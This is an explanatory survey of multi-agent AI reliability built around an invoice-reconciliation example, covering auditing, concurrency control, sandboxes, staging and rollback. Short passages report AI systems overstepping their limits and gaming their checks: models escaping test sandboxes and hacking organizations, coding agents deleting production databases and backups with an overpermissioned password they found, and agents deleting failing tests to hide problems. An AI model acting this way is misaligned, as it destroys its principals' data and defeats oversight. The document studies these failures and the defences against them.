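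The researchers also tried a prompt from an earlier benchmark for tracing failures in agent teams. On seven of the attacks, average recall was 64% with that prompt and 96% with their own. For false intermediate results, recall was 49% with the earlier prompt and 83% with theirs. The earlier prompt has the auditor identify which agent made a mistake, whereas the researchers also told the auditor that an agent was malicious and described what it might want. Some of the improvement therefore comes from giving the auditor more information about the attack.

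The paper doesn't report how often the auditor accuses an agent when none is malicious. The researchers ran teams without an attacker to measure the protocol's speed, but they give no audit results for those runs. If the language model followed its instructions, it would accuse an innocent agent every time.

Laws and colleagues reply that users only need to call the auditor when they suspect a problem, such as a wrong answer. But honest agents also give wrong answers. With no attacker, the GPT-6.1 Sol teams failed 9 of 100 runs and the Qwen3.8-27B teams failed 62. Suppose users ask for audits of 100 wrong results, and malicious agents caused ten of them. Even if the auditor finds all ten culprits, it also accuses 90 innocent agents, so only one accusation in ten is right. A reputation system that recorded these accusations would punish many honest agents.

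A fairer test would let the auditor answer "nobody" and include successful runs and honest mistakes as well as attacks. By the formula for error-free trials, if the auditor accused no one in 100 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on its false accusation rate would be 3%. Until someone runs such a test, the furniture maker should treat the auditor's answer as a reason to check the named agent's work, not as proof of wrongdoing.

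A well-ordered record doesn't by itself improve the work. In *VST*, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) gave a team of trading-research agents structured messages that a program could check and replay. A model that used these messages to forecast the team's later guidance was no more accurate than one that got the same information as free text.

### Attestation along a chain

In the invoice job, the furniture maker's purchasing agent (A) now delegates to the accounting agent (B), which delegates to the reading agent (C). With the signed record, A can verify that C reported 1,200 hinges and that B then calculated €10,200, but not whether B compared C's number with the delivery note.

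B could add an attestation, such as "I compared all of C's readings with the notes". A can verify that B signed it, but the attestation is still a work report and may be false. A usually can't inspect C's work directly, so it has to rely on B's checking.

How well B checks C's work can greatly affect how many errors remain. Suppose C misreads 20 of the 1,000 delivery notes. Two wrong quantities remain if B checks every reading and catches 90% of the errors, but all 20 remain if B passes everything on unread. B can attach the same attestation in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain, each agent may act as an "unthinking router" that passes work along without questioning it. The next agent then learns nothing more about the result from the previous agent's signature.

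A longer chain makes this harder to judge. If C passes some of the notes to a fourth agent, D, then B relies on C's checking, and A relies on B's judgment of C's checking. If each of three agents does its promised check 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three checks happen only 73% of the time.

Proofs of execution don't remove this dependence. VET can treat C as one of B's tools and prove that C's server sent the reply "1,200", but it assumes that the tools work properly. Grigor and colleagues also leave teams of agents to future work. Even if B and C each proved that they had run the agreed model, C's model could have misread the note and B's model could have missed the error.

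The furniture maker can test B's checking as it would test any reviewer's, by sampling the readings B accepted and comparing them with the notes. A contract that makes B liable for C's mistakes would give B a reason to check, but wouldn't show whether B had checked.

For some facts, agents can pass the original evidence along the chain instead of asking others to take their word. If C fetched the delivery count from the warehouse's web server, it could attach to its message a web proof of the server's reply. Anyone could then see, without trusting B or C, that the warehouse reported 1,020 hinges and C reported 1,200. They would still have to trust the warehouse's count, and if the only record were a handwritten note, someone would still have to read it.

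## How agents working at the same time damage shared state

The furniture maker could have proof of every step its agents took and still pay the twelve urgent invoices twice. Both agents had permission to write to the ledger, and each did its task correctly. The damage came from the order in which their reads and writes reached the ledger.

### A lost update and a stale read

Suppose that at 9:00 the ledger lists €310,000 of invoices as paid and the bank account holds €900,000. The table tracks only the twelve urgent invoices, not the new batch.

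| Time | Event | Marked paid in the ledger | Marked paid in the accounting agent's copy | Bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The accounting agent copies the ledger | €310,000 | €310,000 | €900,000 |
| 10:00 | The payment agent pays the twelve invoices | €358,000 | €310,000 | €852,000 |
| 11:00 | The accounting agent writes its copy back | €310,000 | €310,000 | €852,000 |
| 18:00 | The payment agent pays the twelve again | €358,000 | €310,000 | €804,000 |

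This is called a lost update. By the evening the ledger's total is right again, so the missing €48,000 shows up only in the bank account.

In a *stale read*, an agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. Suppose the hinge supplier owes the company a €2,000 credit for returned goods, which the company may deduct once from any invoice. The ledger calculates the remaining credit from the deductions recorded in the invoice rows. The accounting agent is working on invoice 612, for €5,000, while the purchasing agent settles an older invoice for €4,000.

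| Time | Event | Credit left in the ledger | Credit the accounting agent relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Both agents read the credit | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| 9:31 | The purchasing agent deducts it from the older invoice | €0 | €2,000 |
| 9:33 | The accounting agent deducts it from invoice 612 | −€2,000 | €2,000 |

The company now pays €5,000 for the two invoices when it owes €7,000. Because the agents wrote to different rows, a search for overwritten data would miss the error.

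### Why long thinking time makes conflicts likely

A conflict needs a gap between reading and writing. *Position*, the paper on concurrency control, points out that a tool call usually takes milliseconds, while the model's reasoning between calls takes seconds to minutes. If other agents change the data an agent relies on at random, λ times a minute on average, the chance of at least one change in t minutes is

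1 − e^(−λt).

Suppose shared state changes every ten minutes on average. If an ordinary program reads and writes within ten milliseconds, the chance of a change in between is about 0.002%. If an agent thinks for two minutes between reading and writing, the chance is 18%, and if it works from a two-hour-old copy, a change is almost certain.

Lyu and colleagues note that agents also read widely, searching whole code repositories or listing every service in a cluster. The more an agent reads, the more chances other agents have to change something it has read. A value in the agent's context then stays out of date until the agent reads it again or is told about the change. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) found that on coding tasks, only 26.1% of agents' references to shared items concerned items they had fetched in the same step. For most of the others, the agents relied on what they had fetched earlier.

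### Serializability

Database engineers call an outcome *serializable* if it matches the result of the participants working one at a time, in some order. Neither ledger example had a serializable outcome. If the payment agent had gone first, the accounting agent would have copied a ledger that already contained the payment marks. If the accounting agent had gone first, it would have finished writing before the payments began. In either order, the company would have paid once. In the credit example, whichever agent went second would have found no credit left to deduct, so a serializable outcome could give the deduction to either invoice, but not both.

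A serializable result can still be wrong. If the warehouse corrects the hinge count for invoice 417 just after the accounting agent reads it, the result is the same as if the agent had finished before the correction, but the company overpays. The company would need something like an evidence file to catch the changed count before 18:00.

### How often agents overwrite each other

In *S-Bus*, published in May 2026, Khan reports that four agents writing to one key (a named item in a shared store) silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials. The store kept only the last write, so the losses follow from that rule and are little evidence of how the agents behave. In a larger test under the same rule, exactly 10 of every 40 contributions survived, which Khan presents as a consequence of the design. The 20 trials matter because, according to Khan, popular frameworks for building agent teams,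 including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no rules about who may write to shared text.

The problem also occurs outside experiments. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced a silent lost update in the ByteDance agent application deer-flow, using the project's own test.

The same paper looked for stale reads in six scenarios modeled on published examples for LangGraph and AutoGen, with 100 runs of each. In five of them the agents had no shared data to change, and none of the 500 runs contained a stale read. In the sixth, three agents shared a workspace, and 90 of the 100 runs contained one. Khan concedes that the contrast partly follows from the definition, since a stale read requires shared data that changes. The count also seems to include harmless cases. In one, an agent had read a task description that began "Plan and execute", and another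 agent later changed the opening to "Continue executing".

Preserving more of the agents' writes doesn't necessarily reduce contradictions. In another *S-Bus* experiment, four agents edited a single shared item, such as an investment plan. A model acting as judge found contradictions in 77 of 90 runs (85.6%) when agents could overwrite each other. It found them in all 90 runs when the system rejected outdated writes and had the agents retry, because more of the conflicting proposals were then saved. For example, one agent might set the share of stocks at 65% and the next at 60% in the same plan. Khan did not check this judge against human reviewers.

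### Four ways to control conflicts

*Concurrency control* is the general name for methods that keep simultaneous work from producing such results. Four of them would affect the ledger in very different ways.

| Method | In the ledger | Cost with slow agents |
|---|---|---|
| Locking | An agent reserves the data it uses until it finishes | The payment agent can't pay the urgent invoices until 11:00 |
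| Checking at the end | The ledger accepts an agent's work only if nothing the agent read has changed | The accounting agent may have to redo two hours of work |
| Separate copies, merged later | Each agent changes its own copy, and software combines them | Agents or people must resolve conflicts, and the merge misses some |
| Dividing the data in advance | Each agent may write only to its own rows | Someone must know beforehand what each agent will need to change |

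**Locking and checking at the end.** Locks can cause a *deadlock*, in which two agents each hold data the other needs and neither can continue. The system then has to stop one agent and undo its work. If the system instead checks for conflicts when an agent finishes, no agent has to wait, but an agent whose work is rejected has to start again, and it may be rejected repeatedly. When 16 agents wrote to one key in *S-Bus*, 85.6% of attempts ran into a conflict. If attempts were independent, an agent with five tries would fail all five 46% of the time.

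The measured costs vary widely. In *Verified Detection*, Khan compared both methods with uncontrolled runs on three small workflows. Checking at the end added about 8% to the number of tokens in one workflow and no detectable cost in the others. Locking raised the cost of the most affected workflow by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A further test with heavier competition gave a simple rule for checking at the end:

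extra tokens ≈ 108% × share of attempts rejected.

Each rejection therefore required about one repeated model response. Some of the low overhead is misleading, though, because in a workflow with an editor and a reviewer, both methods prevented the stale write by discarding the reviewer's work in every session.

Lyu and colleagues got much worse results from the same two methods. Across ten pairs of tasks, locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, with 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Checking at the end was slower than running them one at a time (0.93 times as fast) and used 1.83 times as many tokens. The results were probably worse because the researchers chose every pair so that the agents would conflict, and because a rejection threw away an agent's whole task instead of one response.

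Checking at the end can also miss stale reads by agents that don't change the shared data. In a three-agent workflow for handling problem reports, 3 of 100 sessions still had stale reads under Khan's version of the method, which checked only agents that changed the data. An agent had read an outdated report and passed on its conclusion. The purchasing agent could similarly read the ledger at 10:59 and email the finance manager an outdated total.

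**Separate copies.** A proper merge would have saved the twelve payment marks. At 11:00, software would have compared both versions with the 9:00 original, taken the accounting agent's changes to its 1,000 rows and kept the payment agent's marks in the other rows. But it would have missed that the credit was used twice, because the two deductions were in different rows. *Position* gives a similar example from programming. One agent writes code that calls a function while another renames that function in a different file. The files merge without conflicts, but the program no longer works.

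A model could do the merging instead, but its results may not be consistent. Khan had GPT-4o-mini merge each of 45 pairs of conflicting texts twice, and for two-thirds of the pairs the two results shared less than 60% of their words. Agents also can't do all their work on copies. An agent can test a change in a copy of the ledger, but it has to use the real bank account to pay a supplier.

*Position* supports its argument with PaperBench results from *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026). On this benchmark, in which agents reproduce research papers, agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, agents in a shared workspace 55.5%, and a single agent 57.2%. The study also used Commit0-Lite, in which agents write software libraries, and found that agents in a shared workspace did better than a single agent.

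| Benchmark | One agent | Team in a shared workspace | Team with separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

All these results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the shared workspace, a manager agent assigned the other agents separate files and warned them not to interfere with each other. Geng and Neubig suggest that this worked better on Commit0-Lite than on PaperBench because Commit0-Lite's files and their dependencies were explicit, while on PaperBench the manager had to infer a plan from the paper. Separate copies gave the best results on both benchmarks, but the team cost about twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite. It also took longer on both, partly because changes were merged and tested one at a time.

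Dividing the data among agents works well when the parts are independent, but it doesn't prevent stale reads. When each agent in *S-Bus* had its own item to write and only read the others', the judge found all 600 runs coherent, whether or not the system rejected outdated work. But the two agents that used the credit also kept to their own rows. In the cluster case from Lyu's team, one agent repaired existing services and the other only created a new one, yet the new service copied the faulty version.

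The furniture maker could fix both ledger errors with ordinary database tools. If each row had a version number, the ledger could reject any write based on an old version, and the twelve payment marks would not be lost. For the credit, the ledger could check the balance and deduct from it in one indivisible step. That step would hold a lock for only milliseconds, because the agent would do its thinking beforehand.

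### Letting agents judge which conflicts matter

Many conflicts are harmless. If another agent corrects the hinge supplier's phone number while the accounting agent is working, a check that covers the supplier's whole record will reject the accounting agent's results for no good reason. CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built in June 2026, instead tells an agent what has changed and lets its model decide whether the change matters. It works like this:

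1. Before the agents start, the system ranks them. They run at the same time, but the final result should match the one they would produce by working one after another in rank order.
2. When an agent reads something, the system shows it the changes that higher-ranked agents have made so far and hides those of lower-ranked agents.
3. Writes take effect immediately. Before each write, the tool saves whatever it would need to undo it.
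4. If an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, the system notifies the lower-ranked agent, which redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
5. If writes to the same item arrive out of rank order, the system corrects the order itself, undoing and reapplying writes where necessary.

An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, waits until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

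Suppose the purchasing agent ranks above the accounting agent. When the purchasing agent uses the credit at 9:31, the system notifies the accounting agent that the balance is now zero. The accounting agent enters the full €5,000 for invoice 612 and leaves its other 999 results alone.

The ranking prevents endless corrections. Suppose x and y are both 8. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. Each reads 8 and writes 4. If both received notices, the first would change x to 2, the second would then change y to 1, and they would never stop. If the first agent ranks higher, only the second gets a notice. It sees that x is now 4, changes y to 2, and the work ends with the same values as if the agents had taken turns.

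The researchers prove that the final state matches the chosen order, assuming that each agent can complete its task when working alone, acts only through tools that declare what they read and change, and responds correctly to notices. The assumption about tools rules out free use of a command line, so CoAgent includes another agent that builds suitable tools on request but may not change the system itself.

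To test CoAgent, the researchers built ten pairs of conflicting tasks from office work and repairing computing clusters. They ran each pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash. The table gives the average speed across all ten pairs and the result of one run of the cluster case.

| Method | Average speed, ten pairs | Time, cluster case | Right result, cluster case |
|---|---|---|---|
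| One agent at a time | 1.00× | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No control | About 1.5× | 31.8 s | No |
| Locking | 1.04× | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Checking at the end | 0.93× | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 32.8 s | Yes |

In the cluster case, CoAgent notified the second agent that the faulty version had been replaced, and the agent repaired its trial copy with one command. By contrast, checking for conflicts at the end threw away about 32 seconds of that agent's work. Across all ten pairs, CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time. Without any concurrency control, only 13% of trials ended correctly.

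CoAgent's correctness was about 5% below that of agents working one at a time. In five of its 100 trials, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. A stronger model would probably do better, but in a ledger such an error would give no sign that anything was wrong, just like the original conflict. The tests also used only two agents at a time, so they don't show how well the method works for a large team.

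### Failures with other causes

*Position* argues that many failures blamed on poor communication are conflicts over shared data. In one example, every message is clear and the problem is entirely one of timing. An agent sends out a plan, a second agent sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives.

It is much less certain how many failures are of this kind. Cemri and colleagues classed some failures as misalignment between agents, and *Position* traces these to stale reads and inconsistent data. But Khan finds concurrency failures largely absent from such classifications, which mostly record problems like repeated steps and actions that don't match an agent's reasoning. Khan attributes this absence to current benchmarks, which rarely make agents compete for the same data. If so, the classifications can't show how common these conflicts are in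 practice. Khan treats finding them in the records of working systems as an open research problem.

Concurrency control can't make up for a badly planned task. In two runs on one software library, Geng and Neubig gave every agent a separate copy. One run passed 34.3% of the tests and the other 8.7%, compared with 17.4% for a single agent working alone. In the worse run, the manager never assigned a file that much of the library depended on.

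Better reasoning can also sometimes catch a conflict. Lyu and colleagues contend that no stronger model would have acted differently in the cluster case, since every step was correct when the agent took it. But the repairing agent's final check listed the new trial copy, and the agent decided that the copy was outside its task. A more careful agent might have checked which version the copy was running. This was possible only because the copy already existed at the final check, and even a careful agent cannot detect a change made after its last check.

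The concurrency account therefore covers tasks in which agents read or change the same data while others are working on it. To test whether concurrency caused a particular error, the furniture maker could restore the 9:00 ledger in a test system and run the agents one at a time, several times in each order. The erased payment marks would not recur in any of those runs, but an agent that misreads 1,020 as 1,200 would probably do so again.

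## Sandboxes, staged changes and rollback

A test copy of the ledger is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where an agent can act without affecting outside systems. The furniture maker could also have the accounting agent do the real job there, then decide which of its changes to apply to the ledger.

### What a sandbox confines

| What the sandbox limits | Example for the accounting agent |
|---|---|
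| Files | It can read the invoices and delivery records but write only in its own folder |
| Processes | Programs it starts can't stop or alter other programs on the machine |
| Network | It can reach the warehouse's server and no other address |
| Credentials | It never sees the server's password, because a separate program adds it to each request |

These limits work only if the isolation holds. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had escaped from tests, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

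Even with a perfect sandbox, the company must decide which outputs to release. At 11:00 the accounting agent has a finished copy of the ledger in its folder, where the payment agent can't use it. Copying the whole file back would erase the twelve payment marks, but copying nothing would leave the company without reconciled invoices.

A sandbox also allows any amount of damage inside its limits. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleanup command that deletes many files, which the sandbox doesn't stop because they are all in a folder where the agent may write.

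### From a shadow copy to a commit

Cordon, a system from June 2026, decides what to let out by treating everything an agent does for one task as a single transaction. It uses *staging*, which means holding an agent's changes and outgoing actions back until something has checked them. The *commit* is the step that makes them permanent or visible to others, and *rollback* restores shared state to what it was before the task began. In the invoice job, Cordon would work like this:

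1. **Shadow copy.** The accounting agent's writes go to a private copy of the ledger. The agent sees its own changes when it reads a row again, but the payment agent, which reads the real ledger, doesn't.
2. **Queue.** If the agent emails a supplier about a disputed invoice, the email waits in an "outbox" with its recipient, its content and a key that helps prevent a second sending.
3. **Record of influence.** Cordon gives every tool result an identifier. When the agent uses a result to produce a summary, a ledger entry or an email, Cordon adds a link between them.
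4. **Validation.** When the agent has finished, Cordon examines the staged changes, the queued actions, the links and the agent's permissions together.
5. **Commit or rollback.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the approved changes to the real ledger and releases the approved emails. If it fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the emails.

Cordon's record of influence is meant to catch harm that no single step reveals. Suppose the accounting agent reads a rival firm's purchase order and then writes to the hinge supplier that other companies charge about 10% less. The email copies no text from the purchase order, so a filter that looks for confidential phrases would let it through. Cordon's record would link the email to the rival's prices, and a rule against sending one supplier's prices to another could then block it.

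Before a commit, Cordon records which changes and actions it is about to release. If the computer crashes during the commit, Cordon compares this list with the staged files and their destinations, then either completes the commit or rolls it back. It resends an email only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. If the crash comes earlier, while the agent's commands are still running, a person has to review what happened.

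All this works only for tools Cordon can observe. Cordon blocks the others or records that they may have had effects it can't undo. The prototype's shadow copy consists of files, so a ledger kept in a database would need an equivalent, such as a private copy of the affected rows.

### Checks on the ledger before the commit

Comparing total payments before and after a write can reveal the €48,000 loss, but only if the check uses the right version of the ledger.

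| Version of the ledger | Total marked as paid |
|---|---|
| Real ledger at 9:00, when the agent copied it | €310,000 |
| Agent's copy at 11:00 | €310,000 |
| Real ledger at 11:00 | €358,000 |

The agent's copy has lost nothing from the 9:00 ledger, but it is missing €48,000 that is in the current ledger, which it is about to replace. The check therefore has to compare the copy with the current ledger and run in one indivisible step with the commit. Otherwise the payment agent could pay another invoice between the check and the commit.

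The company could also avoid the problem by merging only the agent's changes into the 11:00 ledger, which would leave the twelve payment marks unchanged. If someone else had changed a row in the batch since 9:00, the software would have to stop and compare the two changes. A plain version check can't do this because it flags harmless and harmful changes alike, as *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out.

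The table shows how several checks would treat the two errors if the agent tried to commit its whole copy.

| Check against the 11:00 ledger | €10,200 on invoice 417 | Twelve erased payments |
|---|---|---|
| The total marked as paid doesn't fall | Passes | Fails |
| No row outside the batch changes | Passes | Fails |
| All 1,000 rows say "approved" or "disputed" | Passes | Passes |
| No amount exceeds its invoice total | Passes | Passes |
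| Each approved amount equals the warehouse's count × the agreed price | Fails | Passes |

The check on untouched rows is stronger than the check on the total, because the total would stay the same if the agent erased the payment mark from one €5,000 invoice and wrongly marked another €5,000 invoice as paid.

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agent tasks in business software, uses a general form of this check. Every difference between the state before and after a task must either match a change the task called for or be in a field on a short ignore list, such as the time of the last update. For the ledger, the company would expect new amounts and statuses in 1,000 named rows. Twelve missing payment marks would match no expected change, so the commit would fail even if nobody had written a rule about payments.

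Checking only for the intended result misses this sort of damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 20 cases in which agents damaged records during one office task. In 18 of them, the agent left the status field alone and altered something else, such as a description or an implementation plan. The benchmark's test checked the status field and counted all 18 as successes.

A benchmark can go further and compare the final database with a known correct one, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does for 507 business tasks. The furniture maker has no correct ledger to compare against, because it relies on the accounting agent to produce one.

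### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an agent running without Cordon always did something harmful, such as changing a sensitive file or sending out a secret. Cordon intercepted the harmful action before the commit in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defenses intercepted 14, detected 5 only after the harm was done, and missed 26.

The researchers built the workflows and the adapted defenses themselves. They based the workflows on tasks from existing benchmarks and paired each of nine types of defense with five types of risk, so each defense faced five workflows. The 14 is the total for all nine defenses, and the test doesn't show how many workflows a company would stop by using several of them together. The workflows also contain the kinds of harm that Cordon's rules describe, so a perfect score is weak evidence that Cordon would stop harms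 its designers didn't anticipate.

Intercepting an action doesn't always prevent it, since Cordon can ask a person for approval. The researchers ran the same workflows with three approval policies:

| | Mean time per task | Total tokens | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.6 s | 1.89 million | 0 |
| Approve every request | 31.4 s | 1.36 million | 45 |
| Reject every request | 23.6 s | 1.42 million | 36 |
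| Mixed | 31.1 s | 1.45 million | 40 |

The lower token counts come largely from risky runs that ended early, so a company shouldn't expect the same saving on harmless work. For harmless tasks, Chen and colleagues report only how many the agent got right. On a subset of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the score was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference they treat as chance. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, the score was 100% with or without Cordon.

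How much Cordon slows harmless tasks is therefore unknown, but the risky workflows suggest a rough figure. Cordon's own processing took 22% to 23% of their running time, excluding the wait for approval. A harmless task with the same proportions would take about 30% longer than without Cordon.

Rollback was fast. The researchers scripted five ways for an agent's step to go wrong, undid the step each time, and tested whether the work could continue. They compared Cordon with commands from Git, the version-control system most programmers use.

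| Method | Median time to roll back | Median differences left behind | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git commands left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding "clean" removed them but didn't restore a changed file permission. Cordon needs only 4.17 milliseconds to roll back because it does most of the work earlier, when it prepares the shadow copy. But the whole sequence of failed step, rollback and test took 179 milliseconds with Cordon, compared with 100 to 111 with Git. The prototype also copies the working folder before each command, so large folders slow it down.

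### Deciding by declared rules

Cordon needs some basis for deciding that a task is valid. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, July 2026) bases the whole decision on rules that a company declares in advance. An agent can only propose a change. An ordinary program, with no language model, reads the current state, checks the proposal against the rules and other agents' overlapping proposals, and either adds the change to a permanent log or records why the change was rejected.

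Chang and Geng prove that the quality of the agent can't affect whether the log obeys the rules. If the log obeys the rules at the start, and the program adds only changes that obey them, the log obeys them after every addition. A poor agent gets more of its proposals refused, but it can't get a forbidden one accepted. The proof assumes that agents can write to the log only through the program.

In the paper's main example, a father is due to pick up Grandma from her home on his way back from the airport, but his flight is late. An agent draws up a new plan that leaves out Grandma and uses the driving time for quiet roads, although the trip now falls in rush hour. The plan is in the right format, so an ordinary database would store it. Mnemosyne rejects it because one trip can't be made in the time allowed and because an accepted commitment can't silently disappear.

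Under another rule, an agent may not solve a problem by removing the evidence of it, as a coding agent does when it deletes a failing test. In the ledger, an agent could not settle a mismatch between invoice 417 and the delivery record by deleting the delivery record.

In nine sets of tests, Mnemosyne accepted none of the planted violations and still accepted valid work. In one set of 60 proposals, it accepted the 23 valid ones and none of the 37 invalid ones. In another test, four language models proposed 40 repairs to plans that were already under way. Mnemosyne accepted 24, none of them invalid, and refused 16. On a single machine, the checks reduced the number of operations the system could handle in a given time by 5.2% to 6.6%.

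Most of the comparison systems were deliberately permissive. Chang and Geng take the results as evidence that proposals couldn't get around the program in the cases tested, and they say it won't detect a hazard missing from the rules. If the furniture maker's rule is that no amount may exceed the invoice total, Mnemosyne will accept €10,200 for invoice 417, and the proof will still hold.

### Deciding by confidence

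*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) presents ACID-Agent, a system designed for data analysis, where it is hard to state in advance what a right answer looks like. The system doesn't need a rule for every kind of error. The agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result in short cycles. If validation fails, the system discards the attempt, keeps it out of the agent's memory, and has the agent try again, up to twice.

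A cycle can fail because the code crashed, because a model reviewing the work found a fault, or because of a measure of confidence. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens and assign each a probability. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

confidence = exp[(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n].

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

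The system calculates confidence in the important parts of the code twice, once with the evidence from the agent's exploration and once without it. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent has to try again. A similar test compares the choices in the code, such as which rows to include, with the alternatives the agent explored. A small local model does these calculations, because token probabilities aren't available from the large models that Sun and colleagues used.

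They compared ACID-Agent with Claude Code on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks.

| Model | Claude Code, score | ACID-Agent, score | Claude Code, cost | ACID-Agent, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.0% | 74.6% | $0.08 | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.12 | $0.61 |

The gain was 10.6 points with one model and only 3.2 with the other, at five times the cost. ACID-Agent's results also varied less between runs. On the environmental tasks, the typical variation in a task's score over three runs was 18.6 points for ACID-Agent and 30.9 for Claude Code.

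A version of ACID-Agent that let failed attempts change the agent's files and memory scored 78.3% on the environmental tasks, compared with 90.0% for the full system. Discarding failed work therefore seems to help the agent itself, as well as protecting others from its mistakes. But the researchers made this comparison only on these tasks, where ACID-Agent had gained most over Claude Code with the same model, so the effect may be smaller in other subjects.

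For invoice 417, a confidence check might even favor the wrong amount. The invoice bills 1,200 hinges, so a model that has read it will probably give "1,200" a higher likelihood than one that hasn't. The agent's figure would then appear to rest on evidence, but that evidence comes from the wrong document.

### Rollback after other agents have worked

Rolling back before a commit only requires discarding the shadow copy, but rolling back afterwards means changing the real ledger, where other agents may have since done legitimate work.

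Suppose the furniture maker commits the accounting agent's changes at 11:00 without losing the twelve payment marks made at 10:00. At noon a bookkeeper discovers that the agent used an old price list for the whole batch. Restoring the ledger saved at 9:00, before the agent began, would remove the wrong amounts. It would also remove the payment marks, and the company would pay the €48,000 again at 18:00.

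Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways of undoing an agent's edit to a small text file after someone else had edited the same file. Restoring the version saved before the agent's edit erased the later work in all eight cases. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, both edits had changed the same line, and the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

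A similar fault appeared in Git. When an agent saved a change and a colleague then saved another, undoing the latest change removed the colleague's and kept the agent's. In a database test, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed despite the lost row.

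The bookkeeper should therefore undo only the accounting agent's changes, row by row, and only where nobody has changed the row since. This requires the old value of every row the agent changed. A staged commit can save these values as it applies the changes.

Backups have to be somewhere the agent can't reach. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two 2026 incidents in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database along with backups. In one, the agent was working from an out-of-date record of the company's systems and deleted the database and its automatic snapshots. In the other, it found a password with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held the database and its backups. Both companies got their data back only because their hosting providers had copies that the agents couldn't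 delete.

Kaya and colleagues also ran 22 scripted mistakes against four common databases. Each vendor's minimum recommended backup setup recovered every protected row that was lost. But on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by mistake was still there after the data had been restored.

They then had small open-weight models work on nine databases with no backups set up in advance. Agents permanently destroyed protected rows in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, but in none of 432 trials on Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. A database's default settings can therefore determine whether a mistake is permanent, although these percentages overstate the practical difference. In more than half of all the trials with losses, the agents destroyed only a spare copy of the orders, and the test setup had removed a log that might have let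 MySQL recover more.

### Payments, messages and compensation

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a complete record of that state, the person or agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. Marking invoice 417 "approved" can meet all three until the payment goes out at 18:00. The payment fails the last two, because the supplier has the money and the company can't take it back by itself. An email to the supplier fails for the same reasons, even if the company deletes its own copy.

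For such actions the company can only use *compensation*, a further action meant to make up for the first. It could ask the supplier to refund €1,530 or deduct that amount from the next hinge order. Either would leave the company with roughly the right amount of money, but the accounts would show two transactions instead of none, and the supplier would know about the mistake.

Compensation needs the same controls as any other action. An agent requesting a refund needs permission, may ask for the wrong amount, and may ask twice if it restarts before recording the first request. The supplier may also refuse. Undoing the second payment of €48,000 would mean recovering the money for twelve invoices, possibly from twelve suppliers.

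The order in which steps are undone also matters. SagaLLM, an earlier system by Chang and Geng, prepares a compensating action for each step of a plan and, according to *POLAR* (2026), runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. For invoice 417, the company would first recover the money and then withdraw the approval. If it withdrew the approval first and the refund never came, the ledger would contain a payment for an unapproved invoice. Mnemosyne blocks any compensating action that would leave a later record without the one it depends on.

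A better model makes fewer mistakes that need compensation, but it doesn't make compensation easier. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only changes to the tools can do that, such as adding a way to cancel an action or moving irreversible steps to the end of a task. If a bank held payments for an hour before sending them, the furniture maker could cancel during that hour.

Cordon's outbox creates this kind of delay, but it works only if every irreversible action goes through it. *MemTX* (2026) stages changes to an agent's memory but does not delay every irreversible action. In four of the six test cases it missed, a corrupted tool result led the agent to take an irreversible action before the system reached a commit it could check.

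The furniture maker's payment agent could cause the same trouble. Suppose Cordon stages only the accounting agent's work and commits it at 11:00. The €10,200 breaks no rule, so it enters the real ledger as "approved". The payment agent, which runs outside Cordon, then sends the money at 18:00. If the company holds the commit until 17:00, a bookkeeper has six more hours to correct the amount before any other agent sees it. But someone still has to compare the invoice with the delivery record during those hours, and a longer wait gives other agents more time to change the rows the accounting agent relied on.

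## How much checking is worth its cost

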